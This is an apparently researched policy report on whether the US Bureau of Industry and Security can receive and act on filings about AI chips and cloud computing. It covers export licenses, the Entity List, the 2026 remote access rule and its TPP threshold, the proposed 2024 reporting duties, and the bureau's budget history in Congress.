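# The capacity of the US Bureau of Industry and Security to act on reports about AI computing

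## What the Bureau of Industry and Security does

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, licenses exports of sensitive civilian technology and enforces the rules on them. Since 2022 those rules have restricted exports of the advanced chips that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. BIS has also proposed requiring companies to report who buys and uses large amounts of computing power, and it has imposed some of these requirements since November 2026. Their value depends on whether BIS can read the reports and act on them.

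BIS is a small agency. Congress gave it $235 million for fiscal year 2026, according to the trade lawyer Olga Torres (2026). The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted 585 funded positions at the bureau in fiscal year 2024, 52 of which were vacant at the end of that year (*Export Controls*, 2025). BIS processed 37,943 license applications in fiscal year 2023. These figures give only a rough sense of scale, because they come from three different years and the enforcement unit has since gained about 50 positions.

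### Export controls, licenses and the Entity List

An export control is a legal ban on sending an item, or the technical knowledge behind it, to certain countries or people, or for certain uses, without the government's permission. BIS administers the controls on dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses, and on certain firearms and commercial satellite items. Its main authority is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and the detailed rules are in the Export Administration Regulations.

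The rules still apply to an item after it leaves the United States. Shipping an American server from Singapore to a buyer in another country is a re-export, and passing it from one company to another within Singapore is an in-country transfer. Either can require BIS's permission, so the bureau can claim authority over chips that have been in a foreign data center for years.

To get that permission, called a license, an exporter files an application, which BIS screens against internal watch lists, according to GAO's description of the procedure. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State can then each recommend that BIS approve the application, deny it or return it without action. If they disagree, the application goes through a dispute procedure, and BIS then records the result. An approved license can carry conditions, such as a limit on passing certain technology to China. BIS can also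 visit the foreign recipient, which is called an end-use check. It does this before issuing the license to check whether the buyer is genuine, or after shipment to check whether the goods are where the exporter said they would be.

Most license requirements depend on what the item is and where it is going. The Entity List adds a requirement based on who receives the item. It names foreign parties that the government reasonably believes are involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy, or pose a significant risk of becoming involved. Anyone who wants to send them items under US control needs a license. US authorities had been investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, since 2024 over whether it diverted AI chips to China. BIS added Megaspeed and six linked companies to the list on 23 November 2026 and would probably deny any application to supply Megaspeed,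 according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

A listing has traditionally covered only the company it names, so a legally separate subsidiary could go on buying. In September 2025 BIS adopted a rule to extend the restrictions to any foreign company in which listed parties together own at least 50 percent, such as one owned 30 percent by one listed company and 20 percent by another. BIS then suspended the rule, which is now due to take effect on 10 January 2027, according to The National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026). Until then, a report that names a cloud customer but not its owners may be of little help in applying the Entity List, and after the rule takes effect someone will still have to trace who owns the customer.

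### Why BIS controls advanced chips

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model, and its size is the total number of operations performed. That total depends on how many chips the developer uses, how fast they are and how long they run. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would perform about 8.6 × 10^25 operations in 100 days at full speed. Real runs are slower, so this figure is an upper limit. An official who knows how many chips a company can use, and for how long, can still estimate the largest model it could train. Chips are also physical goods that pass through customs, while a finished model is a file that doesn't have to.

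The Bureau of Industry and Security gives a military reason for the controls. It said its October 2022 and October 2023 rules restrict China's ability to buy advanced computing chips and to manufacture advanced chips "critical for military advantage".

Controls on chip shipments leave a gap because a company can use a chip without possessing it. Companies headquartered in China could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips, but they apparently could rent time on the same chips in data centers elsewhere. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) links this to a sudden rise in chip imports to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand. According to *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, BIS had advised that its regulations did not cover supplying computing capacity as a service, because the provider ships nothing to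 the user.

The remote access rule of November 2026 changed that. It requires a license when a supplier knows that advanced chips are going to a data center that provides large amounts of compute to companies from China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. BIS may learn from an export record which data center received the chips, but it will not normally learn which customers later rent them. It needs another source to identify those customers, and the most direct is a compute report, which is any filing that gives BIS information about advanced chips, large computing clusters, cloud customers or the training of large models.

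### The offices that would receive a compute report

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) divides reports about AI computing among two long-established units, Export Administration and Export Enforcement, and a newer office for communications technology. Each has different powers, so where a report goes depends largely on its legal basis.

Export Administration, with 218 positions in fiscal year 2024, writes the export rules and reviews license applications. An application to send chips to a foreign data center also serves as a report about AI computing, since it identifies who wants the hardware and where it will run. The unit's engineers also determine whether an item needed a license, and enforcement agents rely on those determinations to obtain warrants and file charges. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Budget Estimates, Fiscal Year 2026* lists 33 technical staff doing this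 work for about 150 criminal investigators.

The same unit surveys companies under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government collect information about the country's industrial base. In 2024, BIS proposed using this power to gather regular reports on large training runs and computing clusters. A company that files a report is usually content to hear nothing more, unlike a license applicant, who wants an answer and will complain if none comes. A backlog of unread reports could therefore grow without anyone outside the bureau noticing.

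Export Administration has other work that could crowd out such reports. It conducts Section 232 investigations into whether imports threaten national security, and the president can base tariffs on the findings. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads BIS, told a House committee that the bureau had launched more than a dozen of these investigations, and he asked for another $20 million for the program (Kessler 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*).

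According to Kessler, Export Enforcement had 299 positions and $122 million in fiscal year 2026. Its special agents are criminal investigators. Its analysts look for foreign companies that make suspicious purchases and recommend restrictions on them. Its officials abroad, of whom there were 25 that year, carry out end-use checks and work with foreign governments. Any report that suggests a violation would naturally go to this unit.

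The bureau is probably also responsible for reading the notices that the remote access rule requires in place of some licenses. The rule added a license requirement for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, but it exempts sales to qualifying buyers with US headquarters if the exporter reports them, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Anyone using a second exemption, for commercial recommender systems (software that suggests products or content to users), must also report its use, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026). Neither kind of transaction goes through the license review that would otherwise apply, so if nobody reads the notices, the government has given up that review without getting a later check in its place.

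The Office of Information and Communications Technology and Services (OICTS) deals with foreign technology inside American networks and supply chains, whereas export controls govern what leaves the United States. The office can recommend that the commerce secretary prohibit a transaction or attach conditions to it. In 2024, BIS also proposed requiring US cloud providers to report on their foreign customers, and OICTS would probably receive those reports. The providers would gather the information through customer verification, which means checking who a customer is and who owns it.

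OICTS already receives some filings through an online portal, opened in March 2025, where companies submit declarations and requests for authorization. Kessler described the office as heavily focused on its rule against Chinese and Russian technology in connected vehicles. He expected its volume of work to remain steady and asked for no additional money. He said BIS would consider rules for other sectors once the vehicle work became routine. If a large number of cloud reports arrived before then, the office would not have budgeted for them.

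A single case could need all of these people. Suppose a US cloud provider reports that a customer in Singapore has rented several thousand chips for three months and that the customer's parent company may be Chinese. The office that receives the filing has to pass it on. An engineer has to judge how large a training run the rental would allow, an analyst has to establish who owns the parent, and an agent may have to obtain the provider's records. The report can stall at each handover.

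### Four parts of capacity

To act on a report, BIS must be able to receive it, analyze it, decide what to do about it, and enforce that decision. BIS can have some of these abilities and lack others, and each gap requires a different remedy. For example, a new database will not help if no senior official will sign an order.

BIS can receive reports only if there is a legal duty to file them, an office that accepts them and a format its staff can use. While BIS treated rented compute as outside its rules, foreign data centers had no reason to apply for licenses to serve Chinese customers, so the bureau had no applications to examine. The new rule only partly closes this gap. BIS expects exporters to keep records of a data center's checks on its customers, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), but the bureau cannot use those records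 until an official asks for them. In the Megaspeed case, Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 but did not seek Nvidia's sales records until May 2025, according to the official timeline in MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe*.

BIS has trouble turning even the information it already holds into findings. Its staff write reports on the reliability of foreign parties and store them on a classified website that few officials at the Departments of Defense and Energy can access. Energy officials told GAO that they do not always know when such a report exists, so they may not look for it. GAO recommended that Commerce make all relevant information on license applications easier for the other departments to reach. Commerce agreed, but in December 2025 it told GAO that it did not plan to respond further to the audit's recommendations. Compute reports would add more records to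 a system in which officials already have trouble finding useful ones.

The bureau's decisions are the part of its work that outsiders find hardest to observe. Four anonymous former Commerce officials told CBS News that decision-making had stopped. One said the department's enforcement officers had found suspicious activity at Southeast Asian sites that had received Nvidia chips, and that directors took no action. Another former employee said Kessler insisted on handling even the most minor decisions himself. Commerce did not respond to the request for comment. These accounts come from people who have left, some of them plainly angry, but one part is easy to check in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* reports that the journal showed no additions to the Entity List after 9 October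 2025, and that the previous gap of a full year was in 2008. The next additions were Megaspeed and the six companies linked to it.

The gap does not prove that BIS was unable to decide, because the government may have preferred to list nobody while it negotiated with China. BIS timed its latest suspension of the 50 percent ownership rule to match the trade truce between the two countries. Officials outside the bureau also make some of the decisions. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the remote access rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. If policy is the obstacle, more analysts would produce more findings, but officials would still not act on them.

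Enforcement also requires staff and the cooperation of others. Kessler told Congress that his enforcement officials had more cases and leads than they could handle. In its budget request for fiscal year 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security reported 23 cases per field agent in one passage and 26 in another. It said that agents doing comparable work at the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations have 6 to 10. The bureau was asking for more money, so it had good reason to choose a comparison that made its caseload look heavy, but even a much smaller difference would leave little time for leads from a new source.

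The Megaspeed investigation also depended on people BIS does not direct. Commerce carried out its on-site check with Singaporean authorities in June 2025, and the Justice Department later took the lead in the criminal case. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its own no-sell list, also in June 2025. The Entity List designation, which binds all other suppliers of US-controlled items as well, came 17 months later.

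## Which reports about computing reach the bureau

BIS has drawn up four schemes since January 2024 for collecting information about AI computing. Two are in force, and both track hardware: a January 2025 rule for companies that make and package chips, and the remote access rule. BIS proposed the other two in 2024 to find out who rents computing power and who trains large models, but it has adopted neither.

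### Cloud customers: the January 2024 proposal

On 29 January 2024 the Commerce Department published a proposal for US cloud providers, based on two executive orders. President Trump's Executive Order 13984, of January 2021, told Commerce to make providers verify the identity of their foreign customers, because foreign hackers were renting American servers, attacking from them and abandoning them before investigators could identify anyone. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, told Commerce to make providers also report whenever a foreign customer used their servers to train a large AI model.

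The proposal would require a provider to run a written customer identification program. The provider would record each foreign customer's name, address, email address, telephone number and means of payment, and the IP addresses used to access the account. For a corporate customer, it would also identify anyone who controlled the company or owned at least 25 percent of it. A provider cannot tell that a customer is foreign without checking, so in practice it would have to check everyone. Foreign companies that resell American cloud services would need their own programs.

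Most of those records would stay with the provider. Once a year, the provider would send BIS a certification describing how it verified identities, how many customers it had and which foreign resellers it dealt with. BIS could learn from this whether the provider had a system for verifying identities, but not who the customers were. If a foreign customer or country turned out to be a problem, Commerce could order providers to restrict or close the accounts involved.

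A provider would have to file a report on AI training within 15 days of learning of a transaction with a foreign customer that resulted, or could result, in the training of a large AI model with capabilities useful for malicious cyber activity. The report would identify the customer and give the training run's estimated number of operations, its expected start and end dates, the type of chip, and the measures that protected the finished model from theft. Commerce left the technical threshold to a later notice. Executive Order 14110 set a provisional threshold of 10^26 operations, on a cluster in a single data center with a capacity of 10^20 operations a second.

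The words "could result" would probably have led cautious providers to report large rentals of every kind, because a provider can see how many chips a customer rents but often cannot see what the customer runs on them. BIS would then have had to sort the training runs from the rest.

The proposal was also limited to American providers and the companies that resell their services. A Malaysian company that bought its own Nvidia chips and rented them to Chinese developers would not have had to file anything.

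### Training runs and clusters: the September 2024 proposal

Eight months after BIS's proposal on cloud providers, the Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) set out a second proposal, which would require reports from companies that build AI models and computing clusters. Executive Order 14110 had directed Commerce to use the Defense Production Act to collect this information, according to Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024), and BIS planned to add the requirement to its existing regulations on industrial surveys.

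A US company would have to notify BIS every quarter if it was training a model using more than 10^26 operations, or if it was acquiring or building a computing cluster with a theoretical maximum of more than 10^20 operations a second and network links faster than 300 gigabits a second. The same would apply if it planned to do either within the next six months.

In its quarterly notice, a company would report little more than that such an activity existed. BIS would then send questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. The questions would cover its training plans and the security around them. They would also cover who owned and held the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), how the company protected them, and how the model performed in structured testing, according to Skadden's *US AI Industry Reporting for Duty* (2024). A company with nothing left to report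 would have to confirm each quarter that it had no such activity, a duty that AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) also notes. These confirmations would continue for seven quarters.

BIS estimated in the proposal that at most 15 companies were above the thresholds and that together they would spend about 5,000 hours a year on compliance, or about 330 hours each if all 15 filed. The estimate leaves out the time officials would spend writing questions and reading answers. But 15 companies could send no more than 60 quarterly notices a year, far fewer than the bureau's tens of thousands of license applications. BIS would also have controlled much of its workload, since it could choose how many questions to ask.

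Few organizations filed reports because the thresholds were high. The threshold of 10^20 operations a second is the theoretical speed of about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at 16-bit precision, a common number format for training. The 10,000-chip run in the previous section's example would have fallen just below the threshold for total operations, so its developer would not have had to report it.

BIS collected some data of this kind in 2024. The White House announced on 29 January that Commerce had used the Defense Production Act to compel developers of the most powerful AI systems to report information, including the results of safety tests. BIS later called this a pilot survey. It does not appear to have published how many companies answered or what it did with the answers. The pilot therefore shows that BIS could send out questions, but it is little evidence of whether BIS could use the replies.

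### The revocation of Executive Order 14110

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. Three days later he ordered agencies to review what they had done under it and to suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicted with his own AI policy.

The revocation removed the instruction behind the September 2024 proposal and the order's definition of a "dual-use foundation model", the class of models that BIS's questions concerned. The Defense Production Act did not depend on the order, so BIS could in principle use the act to propose similar reports again, provided that Congress renews the act's survey powers, which otherwise expire. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists the September proposal as neither enacted nor finalized.

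The revocation of Biden's order removed only one of the cloud proposal's two legal bases. That order supported the reports on foreign customers who train large models. The customer identification programs and yearly certifications rested on Executive Order 13984, which Trump issued in 2021 and which the revocation did not affect. Commerce could therefore still finish the identification rules with fairly little legal difficulty, but it would need a new legal basis for the reports, which matter most for AI. It has not issued a final version of either part.

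Under these proposals, American companies do not currently have to tell BIS when they are about to train a very large model, and American cloud providers do not have to report when a foreign customer is doing so.

### Chip foundries and packagers

The January 2025 rule applies much earlier in a chip's life, when it is being manufactured and packaged. Foundries manufacture chips that other companies design. Packagers, which the export rules call outsourced semiconductor assembly and test (OSAT) companies, turn the bare pieces of silicon into finished components. Either can break the law unintentionally if a customer lies about what a chip is for. In 2024, for example, chips that the Taiwanese foundry TSMC had made for a Chinese design company reportedly turned up in an AI processor from Huawei, which US rules barred from buying them.

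In *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said that it was responding to requests for more guidance on checking customers. Under the rule, when a foundry makes a logic chip with an advanced manufacturing process, BIS presumes that the chip is a restricted data center chip. The foundry has to show otherwise before it can ship the chip without the corresponding license.

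A foundry can show that a chip is not a leading AI chip by relying on the designer's reputation. BIS vets designers and lists those it has "approved". It also recognizes "authorized" designers, which it has not yet approved but which come from countries it trusts. Alternatively, a trusted company can package the chip and attest that it is too small to be a leading AI chip. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*, the finished chip must then contain no high-bandwidth memory and have fewer than 35 billion transistors if exported in 2027, or fewer than 40 billion if exported from 2029. By comparison, Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion.

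Because BIS has not itself approved the authorized designers, foundries must collect information about them on a standard customer-vetting form and report it to BIS. Only a handful of foundries make such advanced chips in quantity, so BIS should be able to learn which ones file and notice when one stops reporting.

The remote access rule tightened this system. According to The National Law Review, the rule removed two of the ways a foundry or packager could overcome the presumption for designers with links to the countries of greatest concern, or to the five countries for which it added a license requirement. It also requires a license for a restricted data center chip, whatever its destination, if the designer is neither approved nor authorized. Chip designers from Israel cannot qualify as authorized, and Holland & Knight, in *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), expects immediate disruption for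 those that BIS has not already approved. BIS will therefore receive some information in license applications, or in designers' requests for approval, that it might otherwise have received in foundry reports.

Foundry reports can help BIS spot a company that is secretly designing chips for a restricted buyer, but BIS cannot learn from them who will use the chips years later or for what.

### The license duty in the remote access rule

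The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the rule as *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It uses the term "Super Intelligence" where older rules have "Artificial Intelligence", because an executive order now requires the new term. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, but companies have to comply in the meantime, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes in *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026).

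The central duty is in section 744.24 of the export regulations, which requires a license for chips that a seller knows are going to data centers serving Chinese and other restricted companies. It applies when those companies have access to more than 12,000,000 TPP (total processing performance, a measure of chip speed), and it also covers servers containing the chips. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney counts 22 countries in all, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. BIS will judge license applications case by case.

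Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that "knowledge" in export law includes awareness that something is highly probable. A seller therefore has to ask a foreign data center whether its customers have owners in the restricted countries. If the data center refuses to answer or cannot, the seller has to resolve that warning sign before it ships. BIS can also tell a company that a particular sale needs a license, which would let the bureau act on a report without first changing the rule.

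The duty to get a license can arise long after the sale. Suppose a data center in Malaysia buys chips to serve Malaysian banks and two years later rents them to a Chinese AI developer. If the rental exceeds the threshold, the data center's owner or operator, or whoever makes the transfer, needs a license at that point. Morrison Foerster notes that this holds even if the company holding the chips had no part in the original sale. Sellers that ship without a license must tell their buyers about this duty.

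The rule also covers indirect customers. According to Jones Day, a license can be required if a data center rents computing to an intermediary that trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one. Even the data center would find it hard to identify such arrangements, because it may know nothing about the intermediary's contracts with its customers.

Section 744.24 doesn't seem to cover data centers inside the United States, because nobody exports the chips in them. The January 2024 cloud proposal would have covered a Chinese company that rented chips in Virginia if the company trained a large enough model. It left out the Malaysian provider, which the remote access rule covers.

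### The 12,000,000 TPP threshold in chips

Total processing performance (TPP) is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. Nvidia's specifications for the H100 give a speed of about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, without the shortcut that skips zeros. The H100's TPP is therefore about 15,800 (1,979 × 8).

Under the export regulations, as CustomsMobile reproduced them in August 2026, an applicant finds the aggregate by adding up the TPP of each chip. The license duty begins at an aggregate of 12,000,000. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so it takes about 758 of them to reach that threshold, or about 95 servers with eight chips each. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so about 330 are enough.

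This threshold is far lower than those in the 2024 proposals. At 16-bit precision, 12,000,000 TPP is 7.5 × 10^17 operations a second, less than a hundredth of the speed at which a company would have had to report its cluster. Running at full speed for 100 days, the chips would perform about 6.5 × 10^24 operations, around a fifteenth of the reporting threshold proposed for a training run.

A customer just below the threshold could still train a serious model. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, which calculate about as fast as H100s. The same training on 750 H800s would take a little over five months. Leading developers now use far more computing than that, so the threshold is better at slowing a Chinese company than at preventing it from training useful models.

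TPP measures speed, so the threshold does not depend on how long the chips are rented. On its face, it would cover a Chinese company that rented 800 H100s for one day but not one that rented 700 for a year, even though the second company could perform over 300 times as many operations.

The rule is also somewhat unclear about whose computing counts toward the total. In explaining it, the Bureau of Industry and Security refers to computing for "an entity" in one place and for "companies" in another. If a data center rents 200 H100s to each of five unrelated Chinese customers, no single customer is near the threshold, but together they are well above it. Law firms have described the provision both ways. A strict reading, which combines the customers, would cover many more data centers and lead to many more applications.

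A provider cannot escape the rule just by spreading a customer's computing across several buildings, because the rule combines "linked data centers". These are sites whose networks let them share resources and workloads as a single whole. To apply that test, an official has to know how a foreign company has connected its sites, and export records do not normally contain that information.

### Existing services and recommender systems

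Some foreign data centers were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold when BIS published the rule. They must obtain a license within 90 days of the effective date, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". Meeting that deadline depends on how fast BIS decides as well as how fast they apply. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer says the rule leaves open important questions about which existing arrangements qualify for the transition.

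These applications could be the most informative filings BIS gets under the rule, because they would come from the data centers it knew least about and would name the Chinese customers. A separate 30-day allowance for chips already on their way to a buyer on 19 November produces no comparable information.

Companies must report using the exemption for commercial recommender systems, which applies only if the computing serves a qualifying system exclusively. BIS considers these systems a smaller threat to national security than other uses of advanced chips.

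Chips that run recommender systems can also train other models. ByteDance and Alibaba, for example, run very large recommender systems and also develop large language models. An operator might truthfully state in a filing that its cluster is recommending videos. BIS would need a further check, such as the provider's usage records or a visit, to know whether this was still true six months later.

### Monthly reports on chips in five countries

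BIS chose Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand for the rule's added license requirement because it sees a higher risk that buyers there will illegally pass on advanced chips. The commerce secretary can add more countries. The exemption for American buyers, which depends on reports to BIS, also covers foreign companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States.

Section 743.10 contains this reporting duty. According to The National Law Review, each report must give:

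- the parties to the transaction and their ultimate parent companies
- the ultimate destination and any additional end users
- the item's export control classification, down to the paragraph
- the product name and stock-keeping unit (SKU), the seller's code for a product model
- the TPP
- the quantity
- the date of the transaction

Reports are due on the first business day of the month after a shipment. A company that ships chips on the last day of a month may therefore have only a day to complete the entry. Reports on the first shipments under the rule would have been due on 1 December 2026.

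Law firms disagree about who has to file. Morrison Foerster assigns the duty to the party that exports, re-exports or transfers the chips, while Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) assigns it to the American recipient. The contents of the report fit Morrison Foerster's reading better, since the seller naturally knows the product code and the classification. A clear answer would help BIS avoid having to remove duplicates because both parties filed, or receiving no report because each left it to the other.

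The reports would let BIS calculate how much computing power American companies are installing in each of the five countries. If a US cloud company received 5,000 H100s in Malaysia, BIS could multiply the quantity by the TPP of each chip to get a total of about 79 million TPP, more than six times the threshold in section 744.24. The company would still need a license to rent more than 12 million TPP of that to a Chinese developer, because its American headquarters exempts it only from the requirement based on destination. But the monthly report would not show such a rental, because the required fields do not cover customers who later rent the chips.

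The fields also omit serial numbers. The license requirement covers transfers within a country as well as shipments to it, so the same chips could appear in one report when a server maker receives them and in another when a data center does. To avoid counting them twice, an analyst would have to match quantities, products and dates. The analyst would also have trouble proving that a chip found in China was one a company had reported in Malaysia, unless the seller's records supplied the serial number.

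Sales to other recipients in the five countries go through the ordinary license process. According to Holland & Knight, chips for the United Arab Emirates now need a license too, unless the transaction involves only companies that the government has already approved. License applications can also contain useful information. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a company that wants to ship H200-class chips to China has to list certain remote users of those chips.

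### What the AI Diffusion Rule would have added

The remote access rule also rescinded the much broader *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS had issued it in January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. It required a license to send advanced chips to any country, with exceptions and limits that depended on the country's tier. It also controlled exports of the weights of certain advanced models.

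BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but did not formally rescind it until November 2026. In the 18 months between, companies were unsure which parts still applied, according to Morrison Foerster. The November rule removed the country tiers, the control on model weights, two license exceptions and a program for approving foreign data centers in advance. BIS kept the provision that extends its authority to advanced chips made abroad with American technology.

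The rescinded Diffusion Rule would have given BIS more information about computing, through license applications or other filings from many countries that now produce none. A shipment of H100s to Germany or Japan, for instance, ordinarily needs no license today unless the seller knows that the data center will serve restricted companies above the threshold. But BIS would have had to process all those filings, most of them about buyers in friendly countries.

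### The dispute over BIS's legal authority

BIS's earlier advice that its regulations did not cover cloud computing dates from January 2009, and BIS confirmed it in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). WilmerHale takes BIS's past support for a bill called the Remote Access Security Act as a sign that BIS thought it needed a new law before it could regulate such services.

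The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says the rule extends existing controls. Since November 2023, a seller has needed a license to supply advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, even if that company operates elsewhere. BIS restated this requirement in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). It now says that supplying chips "for" such a company can include putting them in a third country for the company to rent. Steptoe's *BIS Targets Data Center Remote Access and Imposes Steeper Requirements* (2026) gives the example of a Chinese company that is the exclusive or primary user of the chips.

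If BIS is right, some data centers were breaking the law for three years. The National Law Review describes BIS's position as a retroactive ban, and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about earlier deployments contestable. The objection seems strong where companies relied on BIS's published advice.

The part of the rule that covers new shipments is probably the safest in court, because controlling a physical chip's export based on its intended use is ordinary export law. The duty on a data center that already owns its chips and takes on a new customer is harder to defend, because nothing crosses a border and the chips may not change hands.

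The claim about past conduct could also lead companies to withhold information from BIS. A data center that applies for a license to continue serving a Chinese developer would give BIS evidence of a service that BIS believes may have been illegal since 2023. Its lawyers might well advise it to end the service quietly or divide it into smaller contracts. BIS could reduce this problem by stating how it will treat companies that come forward.

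### Duties in force and duties only proposed

The table lists the filings under each scheme as they stood in early December 2026.

| Status | Filing | Who files | Trigger | What BIS receives | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | License application, section 744.24 | Sellers, and data centers that change how they use their chips | More than 12,000,000 TPP for companies from Macau or arms-embargoed countries | Application for review | Before the shipment or change of use |
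| In force | License application for an existing service | Foreign data centers | Service above the same threshold before the rule's publication | Application for review | License needed by 17 February 2027 |
| In force | Recommender filing | Parties relying on the exclusion | Computing used exclusively for a commercial recommender system | Notice of reliance on the exclusion | When a party relies on it |
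| In force | Chip report, section 743.10 | The seller, though Katten says the recipient | Unlicensed chips for US-headquartered recipients in five countries | Parties, parents, destination, end users, classification, product, TPP, quantity and date | Monthly |
| In force | Foundry report | Chip foundries | Advanced chips for "authorized" designers | Customer-vetting information on the designer | Recurring |
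| Proposed January 2024 | Cloud certification | US cloud providers | Offering cloud infrastructure | Description of customer checks | Yearly |
| Proposed January 2024 | Foreign training report | US cloud providers | Foreign customer who trains, or could train, a large model | Customer's identity and details of the run | Within 15 days |
| Proposed September 2024 | Notice of training runs and clusters | US developers and cluster owners | More than 10^26 operations, or 10^20 operations a second | Notice, then answers to BIS's questions | Quarterly; answers within 30 days |

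## The bureau's budget and the fights over it in Congress

BIS has to ask Congress for money every year. The president sends a request, and the House and Senate appropriations committees each write their own bill. BIS gets the new amount only when both chambers pass the same text and the president signs it. The federal fiscal year starts on 1 October and is named for the year in which it ends, so fiscal year 2027 began in October 2026.

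Congress gave BIS $191 million in each of fiscal years 2023, 2024 and 2025. It raised the amount to $235 million for 2026, and the House and Senate committees now propose a much larger increase for 2027. The table gives amounts in millions of dollars, and its House and Senate columns show the committees' figures. A dash means there is no confirmed figure.

| Fiscal year | Request | House | Senate | Enacted |
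|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | – | – | – | 191 |
| 2024 | – | 191 | – | 191 |
| 2025 | – | – | – | 191, of which the White House withheld 20 |
| 2026 | 303 | 303 | 211 | 235 |
| 2027 | 450 | 450 | 414.2 | None by early December 2026 |

### Why the budget stayed at $191 million

GAO found that BIS's funding rose by $97 million between fiscal years 2013 and 2024, and that Congress provided about $58 million of this in 2022 and 2023. Funding then stayed at $191 million, just as the chip controls of October 2022 and October 2023 were adding to the bureau's work. Because federal salaries rose in 2024 and 2025, the same amount paid for slightly less work each year.

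Spending caps were a large part of the reason BIS's budget stayed flat. The Fiscal Responsibility Act of 2023, which ended a standoff over the federal debt limit, capped most annual spending for 2024 and 2025. Under a cap, more money for BIS generally has to come from another agency. The House text in *FY24 CJS explanatory materials* was fairly generous to BIS compared with the Economic Development Administration, another part of the Commerce Department. It kept BIS at its 2023 level and cut the Economic Development Administration by 49 percent.

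The House and Senate then failed to agree on a regular Commerce bill for 2025, so Congress passed a full-year continuing resolution, a stopgap law that kept BIS at $191 million. Such a law normally holds most agencies at existing levels and provides nothing for new programs, as Rosenberg (2026) explains in *White House Sends Congress ‘Anomalies’ Requests for Stopgap Funding*. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Budget Estimates, Fiscal Year 2025* (2024) had proposed modernizing the bureau's systems, but the resolution probably left that proposal without funding.

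At the Reagan National Defense Forum in December 2023, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said she had about $200 million for export controls, roughly the cost of a few fighter jets, and urged Congress to fund the work properly. Congress left the amount unchanged for the next two years.

Some members of Congress also distrusted the way BIS used its powers. In their report on the 2025 bill, House appropriators called on the bureau to revoke every license to sell to Huawei, the Chinese chipmaker SMIC, or their subsidiaries, according to Export Compliance Daily's *House Panel Wants to Revoke Export Licenses for Huawei, SMIC* (2024). Senate appropriators asked BIS to identify gaps in its rules that let American chip technology reach China without a license, and to examine the parents, subsidiaries and successors of companies on the Entity List, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Senate Panel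 Seeks Scrutiny of Export Control Evasion, Possible Entity List Additions* (2024).

It is harder to show that this distrust kept the budget down. The House committee said it supported the bureau's aggressive approach to China even as it criticized particular licenses, and the caps and the stopgap would have made an increase difficult anyway. Distrust may have had more effect on which work Congress was willing to fund. A lawmaker who thinks BIS approves too many licenses has little reason to fund more licensing officers but may be happy to fund more criminal investigators.

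### The $20 million that the White House withheld

Congress had partly avoided the caps by designating $20 million of the bureau's $191 million as emergency spending, which did not count toward them. But the president also had to agree to the designation before BIS could spend that money.

On 24 March 2025 the White House budget office announced that it would accept only some of the emergency designations in the 2025 law. BIS lost its $20 million in emergency money, or 10.5 percent of its budget. Susan Collins and Patty Murray, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Appropriations Committee, jointly challenged the decision, according to Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire*. Rosa DeLauro, the senior Democrat on the House committee, argued that the law let the president accept all the emergency money or none of it. Elizabeth Warren and five other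 Democratic senators called the decision illegal.

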